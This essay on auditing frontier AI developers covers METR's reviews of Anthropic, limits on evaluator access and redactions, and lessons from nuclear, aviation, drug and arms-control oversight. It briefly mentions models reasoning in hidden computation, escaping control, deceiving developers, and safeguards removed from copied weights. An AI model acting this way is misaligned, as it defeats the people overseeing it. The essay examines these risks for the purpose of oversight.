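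This is reasonable as a judgement about Claude Opus 4.6, but it would not help a company still deciding whether to release a model, because there would not yet be months of uneventful public use to consider. In March, METR also wrote that it would have been less confident without the weeks of public deployment that had already passed. If a company uses a model only internally, such evidence may never exist, and the auditor would have to rely on the sort of evidence that METR found inadequate in May.

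METR also objected to the assumption in Anthropic's argument that the danger would come once AI could fully replace researchers. It pointed out that AI could dramatically speed up research while people still directed the work. METR later found roughly this in its November assessment. The Indian Express reported that human researchers remained in control and that most of the acceleration came from their use of AI models as assistants.

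### What METR had to take on trust

One of Anthropic's arguments in 2025 was that its new models were not dramatically more capable than earlier, apparently safe ones. This argument depended on estimates of the increase in effective computing power that had gone into the new models. Anthropic explained its method, but METR acknowledged that it could not directly verify the figures.

METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to the checklist, to look for contradictions. Anthropic invited volunteers on its internal messaging system and allowed METR to contact them and others privately. By publication, METR had interviewed one person, whose account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's answers.

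Auditors are more likely to learn of a serious omission if they interview many staff rather than one. If one in ten of the relevant staff know about the omission and would mention it if asked, an auditor who interviews one person chosen at random has a 10% chance of hearing about it. Fifteen interviews, about as many as METR held for its November assessment, would raise that chance to 79% (1 − 0.9^15). The real odds are lower, because people with something awkward to say may not volunteer or may stay silent.

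METR warned in 2025 that it had assumed good faith on many points, and that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. Its reviews can therefore reveal an honest company's mistakes, as they did with the checklist, but they cannot show that a company is honest. The reviews of Anthropic's risk reports belong near AAL-1 on the assurance scale. The November assessment looks closer to AAL-2, because METR examined the company's internal data itself.

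More access did not remove the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark results had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Possible reasons are that Anthropic's earlier results were too low and that its models are less finely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

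METR also collected productivity estimates from staff. Those who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. This figure deserves little weight given what METR had said about surveys in May, and it is hard to reconcile with research that was going about twice as fast.

### Who decides what readers see

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's March and May reviews, but it did not. In March, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how two models differed, and in May Anthropic asked for no redactions. But a reader who saw a favourable review in early 2026 could not know whether an unfavourable one would have been published. The best protection was that Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people could have asked about it if it never appeared.

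The Frontier Risk Report removed this veto, so none of the four companies had the right to approve the published text. But they could withdraw without public notice at any point before they approved the use of their confidential information. Readers would not know if a fifth company had withdrawn because it disliked what METR was finding. METR also let companies remove details, and disclosed a removal only when it judged the details highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

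METR disclosed that its need for good relations with the companies had affected the work. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main findings, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Avoiding comparisons is a larger concession than dropping a claim one can't defend, which is ordinary good practice, because customers and regulators would find it very useful to know which company takes the most risk.

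By November, METR could publish freely and announce when Anthropic had used its right to redact. Anthropic's redactions in the two earlier sabotage reviews were small, and METR thought them justified. But this time Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

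Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes it harder for others to check METR's work. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he argued that disclosing what was driving the speedup would be commercially damaging and would give rivals a roadmap, worsening the risks METR worries about. This is a good argument against publishing the evidence to everyone, but a weaker one against showing it to a second independent expert. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a redacted report but give the full text to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator. A regulator with the full November assessment could at least say whether METR's conclusion followed from the hidden evidence.

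### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised stronger outside assessment of Anthropic's models and safety practices. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". This work is separate from the November assessment, which began before the promise.

Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing what the company removed.

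Anthropic plans three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is so far the only organisation in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive less information than METR but, like METR, may publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need the company's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is currently in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Anthropic can therefore still block publication of an outside review on the subject where a leak could do most harm, though it has said it will consider giving SecureBio wider rights later.

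These terms are better than those METR had in the spring, and METR seems to have had to bargain for them. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. METR then publicly proposed that developers should allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about the limits on access. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open.

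The access still excludes customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Companies have obvious reasons to protect all three, but the lack of access to the architecture matters because some of METR's 2025 checklist concerned how a model works internally. For example, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that the model did not do especially large amounts of computation between one visible word fragment and the next, because it might use that computation for reasoning that nobody can read. Without access to the architecture, METR may still have to take the answer on trust.

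Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing inspectors permanently inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The daily work is quite similar, but Anthropic has more control over METR than a bank has over its inspectors. Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement, since it is voluntary, whereas regulators choose a bank's inspectors and the bank cannot remove them.

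Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the power to demand an outside review of the company's risk reports, but Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it had not requested one for the August report. He thought it should at least do so next time. METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway.

### California's voluntary approach

California Governor Gavin Newsom has signed two laws on who audits AI companies, SB 813 and AB 1405, and issued Executive Order N-9-26, but none of these requires a company to have an audit. SB 53 doesn't either, since a developer that uses hardly any outside evaluators can say so in its framework.

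The two laws grew out of different ideas. SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for the state to designate private bodies that would certify developers, who could then use the certificate as a defence if sued over harm. AB 1405 began as a plan for a public register of AI auditors, with a way to report their misconduct. A legal defence would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. A register makes misconduct easier to report, but it gives developers no reason to hire an auditor.

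### Auditors whom the audited company chooses

Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially. According to its website, METR is funded by donations and accepts no fees, though the companies it assesses have given it access and free use of their models. The usual worry that auditors will please whoever pays them therefore applies only weakly to METR. But METR still depends on companies for access, and it says this has affected what it publishes. Commercial auditors will have both problems, and the White House accord leaves each company to hire its own auditors by 31 December.

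The best evidence on how much auditor independence matters comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Gujarat requires its more polluting plants to submit an annual report from an outside auditor, and each plant normally chooses and pays its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 plants, conducted with the state's pollution regulator.

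About half the plants carried on as before. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate team revisited some plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine soot and dust in smoke), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules during the same period reported more truthfully under the new ones, so better auditors alone do not explain the improvement. The plants responded by cutting their pollution modestly, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut most.

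The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell whether random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements had the largest effect. It does show that auditors who look independent can be wrong most of the time about the most important fact, and that different incentives can largely fix this. An AI regulator could copy the design by collecting a levy from frontier developers, assigning the auditors itself and paying a second team to repeat a sample of their tests.

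Gujarat's audit scheme would not transfer perfectly to AI. Only a dozen or so companies develop frontier models and few auditors can assess them, so random assignment would amount to rotating the same few teams, and each new team would need months to learn a company's systems. Repeat measurements would also cover only part of an audit. A second team could rerun OpenAI's jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra, but it could not check by measurement a judgement that catastrophic risk is "very low". The worst polluters in Gujarat probably cleaned up because they feared the regulator, which could punish plants with extreme readings, so an accurate audit of an AI company would have less effect if nobody could act on it.

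The chemical industry's experience is a warning against leaving companies to police each other. American chemical companies adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, a few years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on safety and pollution, but for many years no outsider had to certify that they did. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside the programme. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that between 1988 and 2001 members' plants produced 15.9% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than similar plants outside the programme.

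However, a companion study by the same two researchers found that membership in the programme reduced industrial accidents by about 69%. A plausible explanation is that accidents are expensive and visible, so companies had their own reasons to prevent them, whereas pollution mostly harmed other people and was easy to overlook. If so, AI developers' voluntary promises will be most reliable where a failure would embarrass them at once, such as a chatbot insulting customers, and less reliable for slow or hidden risks, such as weak controls on a model that only staff use.

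The trade association began to require outside certification in the mid-2000s. The pollution studies cover earlier years, before this requirement, so they can't show whether certification solved the problem. The Gujarat results give some reason to doubt that it did, because the companies hired their own certifiers.

To reduce these risks, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also propose a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the board that inspects American accounting firms, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This oversight would serve a purpose similar to Gujarat's repeat measurements, and it could begin before anyone agrees on who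 should pay the auditors.

### Auditing a weak standard

If an honest, well-paid auditor checked whether xAI had followed a framework that says the company "may utilize" certain thresholds, the auditor would have to report that it had, whatever xAI did. The public might see a certificate from a respected firm and think the company is safe. The audit would then do harm by lending credibility to an empty promise.

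It is not enough for a reviewer to check only whether a company followed its own policies. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors also judge companies against regulations and the industry's best practice. METR did something similar in May when it asked whether Anthropic's survey of 16 people could support the conclusion, rather than only whether Anthropic had carried out the survey. METR decided that the survey could not support it.

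But an auditor who goes beyond the company's own standard needs another standard, and none exists yet for the gravest risks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies do not make structured claims about losing control of AI that someone could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape control. Cotra works at METR, so she does not object to outside assessment itself, though she was writing in a personal capacity. In her view, people cannot develop good standards while the evidence stays hidden and the public has to rely on experts' opaque judgement.

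Her argument makes the November redactions look more harmful, because other researchers cannot improve on METR's methods if they cannot see most of the evidence that led to its conclusion. Audits need not wait for a mature science, because much of what companies promise is simple enough to check now, such as whether a filter was running on a certain date, who approved a release, or whether a survey respondent gave the answer that the company reported. On harder questions, an auditor can still say that a company's evidence is too weak for its conclusion, as METR did in May. An audit report should therefore give separate verdicts on whether the company kept its promise and whether the promise was good enough, so that a company whose framework promises nothing substantial cannot advertise that it kept its promises as if that showed they were good enough.

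## Do agreed upgrades get made? Evidence from nuclear power, aviation, medicines and arms control

Supporters of informal arrangements and supporters of status records disagree about whether agreed safety upgrades get made without a published list. AI developers' promises are too recent to settle the question, but nuclear power, aviation, medicines and arms control provide decades of evidence. Some failures in these fields led to official inquiries whose investigators could demand documents.

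### The flood warning at Fukushima

The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 flooded the seawater pumps of a nuclear power station in India. In January 2006 Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), helped set up a study group to consider what flooding could do to nuclear plants. Electricity companies attended as observers, including Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima Daiichi power station.

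The group worked out what would fail if water stood one metre above the ground. According to TEPCO's own account, *Study Group on Flooding and actions taken in response* (2012), water would inevitably enter the buildings and disable equipment such as generators. The Japan Times' *NISA, Tepco knew in '06 of Fukushima tsunami threat* (2012) describes an August 2006 paper stating that a 14-metre tsunami could do this at Fukushima. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the site to a height of up to 15.5 metres and knocked out most of its power, and the cores of three reactors melted.

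So the specialists had described the accident quite accurately more than four years before it happened. Informal dialogue succeeded here in letting them discuss the danger without first agreeing on how likely it was. But the discussion led to very little action.

NISA passed on its concerns orally, at a meeting with the electricity companies' trade federation. According to TEPCO, NISA warned that a tsunami higher than the standard estimate could disable the emergency seawater pumps and damage reactor cores, and said plants with little margin should consider specific measures. It did not mention flooded buildings, the study group's most alarming result. NISA also asked the federation to inform each company's top managers. TEPCO says only that the message reached the general manager of its nuclear division.

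TEPCO had an obvious interest in remembering the request as narrow, and its account is hard to check. The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012), which Japan's parliament appointed, interviewed 1,167 people and found that the regulator, NISA, kept no records of its evaluations or of its instructions to reconsider the plant's tsunami defences. No document records what the companies were supposed to do about the warning in the August 2006 paper. The commission also found that NISA made no rule about the danger, that TEPCO took no steps to protect against it, and that NISA knew of the delay but gave no specific instructions.

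Written requests can fail too, as one did at the same plant. In 2006 NISA also wrote to the companies asking them to check their reactors against new earthquake guidelines. The official deadline was June 2009, but TEPCO decided internally to move it to January 2016. When the earthquake struck, 21 months after the original deadline, TEPCO had made none of the required reinforcements to Units 1 to 3. NISA knew the plant needed them but allowed the delay. The written request made the failure easy for investigators to prove later, but did not prevent it.

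Some of TEPCO's reasons for waiting were reasonable. In 2008 its engineers ran a trial calculation with a larger offshore earthquake and got a flood height of 15.7 metres at one end of the site, compared with the 5.7 metres the company had used since 2002. No earthquake that large had struck off Fukushima in recorded history, and a government disaster council had decided in 2007 not to plan for one. TEPCO asked a society of civil engineers to review the method and, in August 2010, set up its own working group. But it built no interim protection. The commission thought a sound company would have acted on a danger it could not rule out, even though the science was unsettled.

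### Upgrades that Japanese companies did make

Informal practice had a better record with smaller upgrades. *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a technical study by the United Nations' nuclear agency, the IAEA, shows that TEPCO raised equipment for the seawater pumps at Fukushima Daiichi after its own estimates of tsunami height increased. TEPCO also made buildings watertight at its other Fukushima station. NISA had not ordered either upgrade.

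The best example is Tokai Daini, a plant down the coast with a different owner. After the prefectural government published a scenario with a 5.72-metre tsunami, the owner raised the wall around its seawater pumps. The 2011 tsunami reached about 5.4 metres there, higher than the company's earlier estimate of 4.88 metres but lower than the government's scenario, so the wall probably helped.

Raising a wall or a pump costs much less than protecting a whole power station from a 15-metre flood. The companies also accepted the estimates behind these smaller changes, whereas TEPCO disputed the 15-metre estimate. Informal agreement seems to work best when the upgrade is cheap and the company already believes it is necessary.

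Even the completed upgrades were not reflected in the licensing documents. TEPCO never formally submitted its new estimates to NISA, so NISA neither approved nor rejected them, and the permit for Fukushima Daiichi still gave a design tsunami of 3.122 metres. The American Nuclear Society's *Fukushima Appendix E*, which draws on a Japanese government report, mistakenly lists 5.7 metres as the level in the permit. This kind of mistake is easy to make when a company changes its plant but nobody updates the official description.

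### American guidelines for a melting reactor

In the 1990s, American nuclear companies voluntarily adopted guidelines for what staff should do after a reactor core is damaged. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) left the guidelines out of its routine oversight. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*, a former instructor of NRC inspectors recalls telling students that they could not inspect the guidelines or judge whether they worked.

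After Fukushima, the NRC sent inspectors to check all 104 operating reactors, using a list of 11 questions. Every plant had the guidelines, and 97% kept them in the technical support centre, where engineers would help to manage an accident. By this measure, the industry's voluntary initiative had succeeded in spreading a new safety practice to every plant.

The companies had been less careful about keeping the guidelines current. The official in charge of reactor regulation said many plants "have work to do" on training staff or updating the documents. At Braidwood, a plant in Illinois, the NRC found that the latest updates ranged from 2002 to 2011. The control room had only some of the guidelines, and the emergency operations facility kept its copies in a binder marked "Information Only", so nobody there could be sure of having the current text. The NRC's *Summary of Observations Temporary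 Instruction 2515/184* did not treat any single observation as a significant safety problem, but the guidelines are of little use in an emergency if the people who need them have an old copy or have never practised with them.

NRC staff later proposed making the guidelines compulsory, but the commissioners told them to remove the requirement. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Rejects Recommendation to Require Nuclear Plant Owners to Establish Plans*, this meant the agency could neither review the plans nor penalise a company for poor ones. The prediction about reviews proved too pessimistic, since an NRC (2019) inspection procedure lists the guidelines among the things inspectors should check. Regulators can therefore inspect a practice that remains voluntary, which may be a realistic first step for AI, where many safety practices are also voluntary.

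### Written promises that the regulator could not list

American nuclear companies also make written promises, called regulatory commitments, to the NRC. A company might promise to modify a circuit breaker or keep extra fuel for its emergency generators. Like AI developers' voluntary promises, these are specific statements on file with the regulator that do not legally bind the company. If a company breaks one, the NRC can issue a notice to ask for an explanation and a date for correcting the problem.

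The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Management of Licensee Commitments* (2011) found that the agency could not independently list the commitments any company had made. The commitments were scattered through years of letters and licensing papers, and the NRC relied on the companies to track them. Staff estimated that each plant made between three and ten new commitments a year. That would be about 200 to 650 a year across the 65 plants whose commitment programmes the NRC had audited at least once by early 2010.

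The NRC's main check was to audit a sample of each plant's commitments every three years. The managers who did the audits had no agreed way of finding all the commitments to sample from. Of 20 managers interviewed, 40% searched only the NRC's document system, 20% used only their own lists, and the rest combined sources. About half said they would not physically inspect the plant to check that the company had done the work, although all the supervisors interviewed thought managers should. In one case the NRC missed a whole year of commitments, and the manager saw no need to go back for them because the company did its own audits.

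NRC staff also disagreed about what a commitment was. Seven called it a "gentleman's agreement" or "icing on the cake". Of 33 people at the agency, in the industry and at a public interest group, 24% thought the NRC could enforce a commitment. Most NRC staff believed they should never base a licensing decision on one, but the inspector general found cases where colleagues had done so. In one case, a company had promised to run a reactor at less than its licensed power, and managers agreed that breaking the promise could have caused a safety problem. An agency lawyer later said the lower limit should have been in the licence.

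In the most striking case, NRC inspectors found in 2007 that the company had not completed the work required by a safety-significant written commitment from 1979. The regulator had no list that would have shown the commitment as open.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General did not measure how many commitments companies kept, and the NRC could not have supplied the figure because it could not list the commitments. Most of them may have been kept. The auditors also accepted that better three-yearly checks might make a central tracking system unnecessary, and 45% of the staff who were asked about such a system saw no benefit in it, many because of the extra paperwork.

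The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Status of Recommendations* (2013) closed the last of its five recommendations, including one for a tracking tool. That recommendation depended on the result of an earlier review, so an outsider can't tell from "closed" whether the NRC built the tool. A status record for AI should therefore distinguish "done" from "no longer needed".

### The 737 MAX and its outdated safety assessment

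Aviation's records are far more formal than those in the NRC's system of commitments. A manufacturer must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), largely through documents, that a new design is safe before airlines can fly it. After Boeing made changes to the 737 MAX, the documents no longer matched the aircraft.

The change concerned MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Boeing first designed it for rare high-speed manoeuvres and limited each movement of the tail to 0.6 degrees. During flight tests in 2016, the company extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The new version could also act on a reading from a single sensor. Faulty sensor readings repeatedly triggered MCAS on two aircraft, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019. Both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

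The table shows who knew about the stronger version, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general, an international panel of regulators and Boeing's 2021 settlement with prosecutors.

| When | Document or event | Who knew about the stronger MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2016 change | Boeing assesses the hazards of the weaker version. | Nobody, since Boeing had not designed it yet |
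| Early 2016 | Boeing strengthens MCAS during flight tests. It does not consistently update the safety assessments. | Boeing's engineers and, in time, the FAA's flight-test staff |
| 2016 | Boeing asks the FAA group responsible for pilot training to leave MCAS out of the training material. | Not the FAA's training group |
| November 2016 | Boeing's chief technical pilot for the aircraft encounters the stronger version in a simulator. | The pilot and a colleague, who do not tell the training group |
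| March 2017 | The FAA certifies the aircraft. | Not some of the FAA's key certification engineers |
| July 2017 | The FAA publishes its training report without mentioning MCAS. | Still not the training group |

Boeing argued that the FAA had considered the final version of MCAS. FAA flight-test staff did know about the change, but the people who judged the hazard and those who set the training requirements didn't know about it. In its settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements. A jury later acquitted one of them, the chief technical pilot, of fraud. Whatever he intended, the FAA was relying on individuals to tell the right people about a change that Boeing should have entered in the safety assessment.

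An outdated document can do more harm here than no document. Without a safety assessment for MCAS, an FAA engineer would have had to ask for one, but an old assessment gave the engineer reason to believe that somebody had already done the work.

Boeing also postponed a fix without telling the regulator. In 2017 it discovered that an alert meant to warn pilots when two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the new aircraft. It judged that the fault did not affect safety and planned to correct it in a 2020 software update. The FAA learned of this only after the first crash. A working alert might not have prevented either crash, but the FAA had no chance to question the three-year delay because the fault was not in any record it could see.

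### A list of required fixes for every aircraft

Aviation also has one of the best models for a status record. When the FAA finds an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a legal order that specifies the fix, the aircraft it applies to and the deadline. An airline that misses the deadline breaks the law each time it flies the aircraft without the fix.

The owner of each aircraft must keep a record of the directives that apply to it. For each directive, the record gives its number and revision date, how the owner complied and, if the work must be repeated, when it is next due. The record goes with the aircraft when the owner sells it, so a buyer doesn't have to rely on the previous owner's engineers for this information. An owner who wants to fix the problem in another way needs the FAA's approval.

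Even so, airlines sometimes fail to comply. In 2006 and 2007 Southwest Airlines flew 46 aircraft on almost 60,000 flights without the crack inspections that a directive required. After discovering the lapse, it kept flying them for about another week, with the agreement of an FAA supervisor who was close to the airline. Inspections then found cracks in six of the aircraft. The FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million. The directive and the maintenance records made it possible to prove the violation and count the flights involved, but the supervisor's friendly relations with the airline had weakened enforcement.

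A directive can also require the wrong fix. Days after the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on how to respond if the nose pitched down repeatedly. The order did not name MCAS. Four months later, a second 737 MAX crashed. In November 2020, another directive required new MCAS software, a working sensor alert, wiring changes and a test flight for each aircraft before it returned to service. Regulators could confirm these changes on each aircraft because each has its own serial number and maintenance history.

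### A public register of medical studies

Drug companies often promise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that they will study a medicine further after it goes on sale. The study might look for a rare side effect or test the drug in children. A 1997 law required companies to report their progress every year and the FDA to publish the status of each study, but until 2007 the FDA had few practical ways to punish companies that broke their promises.

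At the end of September 2006, the FDA counted 1,259 open study commitments for drugs. Companies had not started 899 of them, or 71%. The FDA classed most of these as "pending" rather than "delayed", because a study is delayed only if it has missed its agreed schedule. A company with a distant or vague schedule could therefore leave a study unstarted for years without appearing to break its commitment. The FDA's overseers also reported in 2006 that many annual progress reports were missing or incomplete.

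In 2007 Congress allowed the FDA to require certain safety studies, set binding timetables and fine companies that failed to meet them. Fines are initially capped at $250,000 per violation but can reach $10 million if the company still does not comply. *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (Woloshin et al., 2017) followed 614 studies that companies had agreed to, or that the FDA had ordered, in 2009 and 2010. After five to six years, slightly more than half were complete and about a fifth had not started.

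The apparent improvement is large partly because these figures measure different things. The 2006 count leaves out studies that companies had already finished, which makes performance look worse than it was. The later research followed a group of studies from the start and included voluntary commitments as well as legal requirements. The law may well have helped by giving companies deadlines, but the difference between the two figures greatly exaggerates its effect.

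A regulator's largest penalty can be hard to use. In 1996 the FDA approved midodrine, a drug for people whose blood pressure drops when they stand up, on condition that the company later confirm its benefit. In 2010, with that evidence still missing, the FDA proposed withdrawing the drug. Patients and doctors objected, and the FDA left it on the market. A regulator that threatened to withdraw a popular AI model over an unfinished safety study would face similar pressure. Smaller penalties that the regulator is willing to impose may be more useful, as long as they are too large for the company to treat as a normal cost.

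### Two ways to limit nuclear weapons

Arms control offers the closest comparison between promises without verification and promises with it, because the same two countries tried both.

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from around the world and remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar promises eight days later. They signed no treaty and agreed no inspections. By July 1992 the United States had completed its withdrawals, and Soviet short-range weapons had left the other Soviet republics for Russia. The two countries took thousands of weapons out of service in less than a year, which is probably the greatest success of any informal arrangement discussed here.

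Conditions were unusually favourable. The Soviet Union was collapsing, and both governments badly wanted its weapons in secure places. They had little time to negotiate a treaty, and the United States no longer had much use for the weapons it was giving up.

The promises were harder to confirm in later years. Russia had also said it would destroy many of the withdrawn warheads, but the United States had no right to count them. In 2004 an American official said that Russia did not seem to have fulfilled all its commitments. Russia's foreign ministry replied that these had been gestures of goodwill, not obligations. The two governments therefore disagreed about whether Russia had made a promise as well as whether it had kept it, and had no agreed record to settle either point.

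New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in February 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on long-range missiles and bombers. Twice a year, each government gave the other detailed data on its forces. The two governments also sent each other more than 25,000 notifications when weapons moved or changed status. Each missile had a unique identifier, so inspectors could check it against its entry in the data.

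Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. In ten of these, the inspectors could visit a base with deployed weapons, receive a list of how many warheads each missile carried, and then choose a missile to check, which the other side could not know in advance. If one in five missiles carried more warheads than listed, ten randomly chosen missiles would have an 89% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.8^10). Both countries met the treaty's limits by the February 2018 deadline.

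Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. In August 2022, after its invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped sending data. It said it would still observe the limits. American officials did not think Russia had gone far above the limits, but they could no longer confirm how many warheads its missiles carried, because satellite images show missile silos but not the number of warheads on each missile. The treaty expired in February 2026.

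Russia's promise changed much less than the evidence that Russia was keeping it. Russia may have complied throughout, but the United States had less and less reason to rely on the promise as the last US inspections grew older. The episode also shows that one side can end negotiated verification when relations deteriorate, just when the other side needs it most.

### What made the difference

The table compares the cases on the features that supporters of formal records consider most important.

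| Case | Was the promise written? | Did the overseer have a current list? | Did outsiders inspect? | Was there a penalty? | What happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima flood warning | No | No | No | No | TEPCO took no steps against a flood on the scale discussed |
| US severe-accident guidelines | Yes | No | Not routinely before 2011 | No | Every plant adopted them; many needed better upkeep |
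| NRC commitments | Yes | No | A sample every three years | A formal notice | Unknown overall; at least one stayed open for 28 years |
| 737 MAX safety assessment | Yes | No, it was outdated | In part | Yes | The FAA certified an unsafe design |
| Airworthiness directives | Yes | Yes, for each aircraft | Yes | Yes | Airlines must make the fix to keep flying; some lapses occur |
| Drug studies before 2007 | Yes | Partly | The FDA reviewed results | Weak | Most open studies had not started |
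| Drug studies after 2007 | Yes | Yes, with timetables | The FDA reviewed results | Fines | Companies finished about half within five to six years |
| 1991 nuclear initiatives | Only as public statements | No | No | No | Fast withdrawals, then doubts about destruction |
| New START | Yes | Yes, until 2023 | Yes, until 2020 | No fines; either side could withdraw | Both sides met the limits; confidence fell after inspections stopped |

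Each of these comparisons involves more than one difference. New START comes closest to isolating a single feature, because its warhead limit stayed the same when inspections stopped. It gives the clearest evidence that inspection adds something to a written promise. The NRC's commitments show that written commitments are of limited use to a regulator that has no list of them. The 737 MAX case shows that a detailed record can mislead when the product changes. The drug studies suggest that penalties and deadlines help, though this is less clear than it appears from the raw numbers.

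Informal agreements are better at starting work than maintaining it. American plants adopted the accident guidelines and the superpowers withdrew their weapons, but later updates and the destruction of warheads were much harder to establish. France's technical dialogue lasted longer, helped by experts who stayed in the field. For an AI developer, this would favour informal contact when somebody first discovers a danger, followed by a written entry for any upgrade that has to last.

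These cases are a biased sample, however, because parliaments and inspectors general investigate failures, while an informal agreement that prevented an accident may leave no record. Fukushima therefore shows how such an agreement can fail, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

### Where AI differs

AI models change much faster than reactors or aircraft. The NRC's audits every three years were too infrequent for some nuclear commitments, and an AI developer may replace its leading model several times in that period. Its staff can also change a model's instructions, tools or safeguards in an afternoon. A record updated only every three years would describe models that nobody used any more, so developers would have to update the entries as part of making each change.

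AI safety also has few settled standards. An inspector can count warheads and a mechanic can look for a crack, and both know what result they need. Nobody yet has a comparable test for whether a model would deceive its developer. The Fukushima engineers faced a milder version of this problem, since they could calculate the height of a flood but disagreed about which earthquake to assume.

Software is also easy to copy. A developer can copy a model to another data centre within hours and remove its safeguards there, leaving the inspected version unchanged, so inspecting one copy reveals little about the others. A missile can be in only one place, and an aircraft that lacks a required part will lack it until somebody installs it. New START's unique identifiers worked partly because making and hiding an extra missile is slow and expensive, whereas copying a model's weights requires only storage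 and access.

The same property makes some upgrades easier. Airlines had to bring each 737 MAX back into service separately, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can give every customer a new filter on the same day. It can also withdraw a filter just as quickly. That helps if the filter blocks harmless requests, but it makes a single inspection less informative, because the filter could be removed afterwards. If the developer has released the model's weights for anyone to download, it cannot force a later safeguard onto copies that other people run, so an upgrade promised after release may never reach many of the model's users. Any safeguard that depends on the developer's control therefore has to be in place before release.

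## Have AI developers kept their written commitments?

AI developers have made written safety commitments to governments since July 2023, and researchers have tried to determine whether they keep them. The answers are less certain than those for aircraft and missiles because few outsiders can inspect a developer's work. Researchers have mostly scored what the companies publish, while watchdog groups have looked for conduct that contradicts a company's written commitments.

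### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

- test their models by attacking them
- share information about risks
- protect model weights
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- label AI-generated content
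- report on their models' abilities and limits
- research risks to society
- use AI on problems such as climate change

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, which they drew from the wording of the eight commitments. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company had cybersecurity practices for its weights, had a programme to detect insider threats, and limited access to the staff who needed it. A company earned a point only if the researchers found something it had published by the end of 2024 that showed it had done what the indicator described. They ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis, so each company influenced its score by choosing what to publish.

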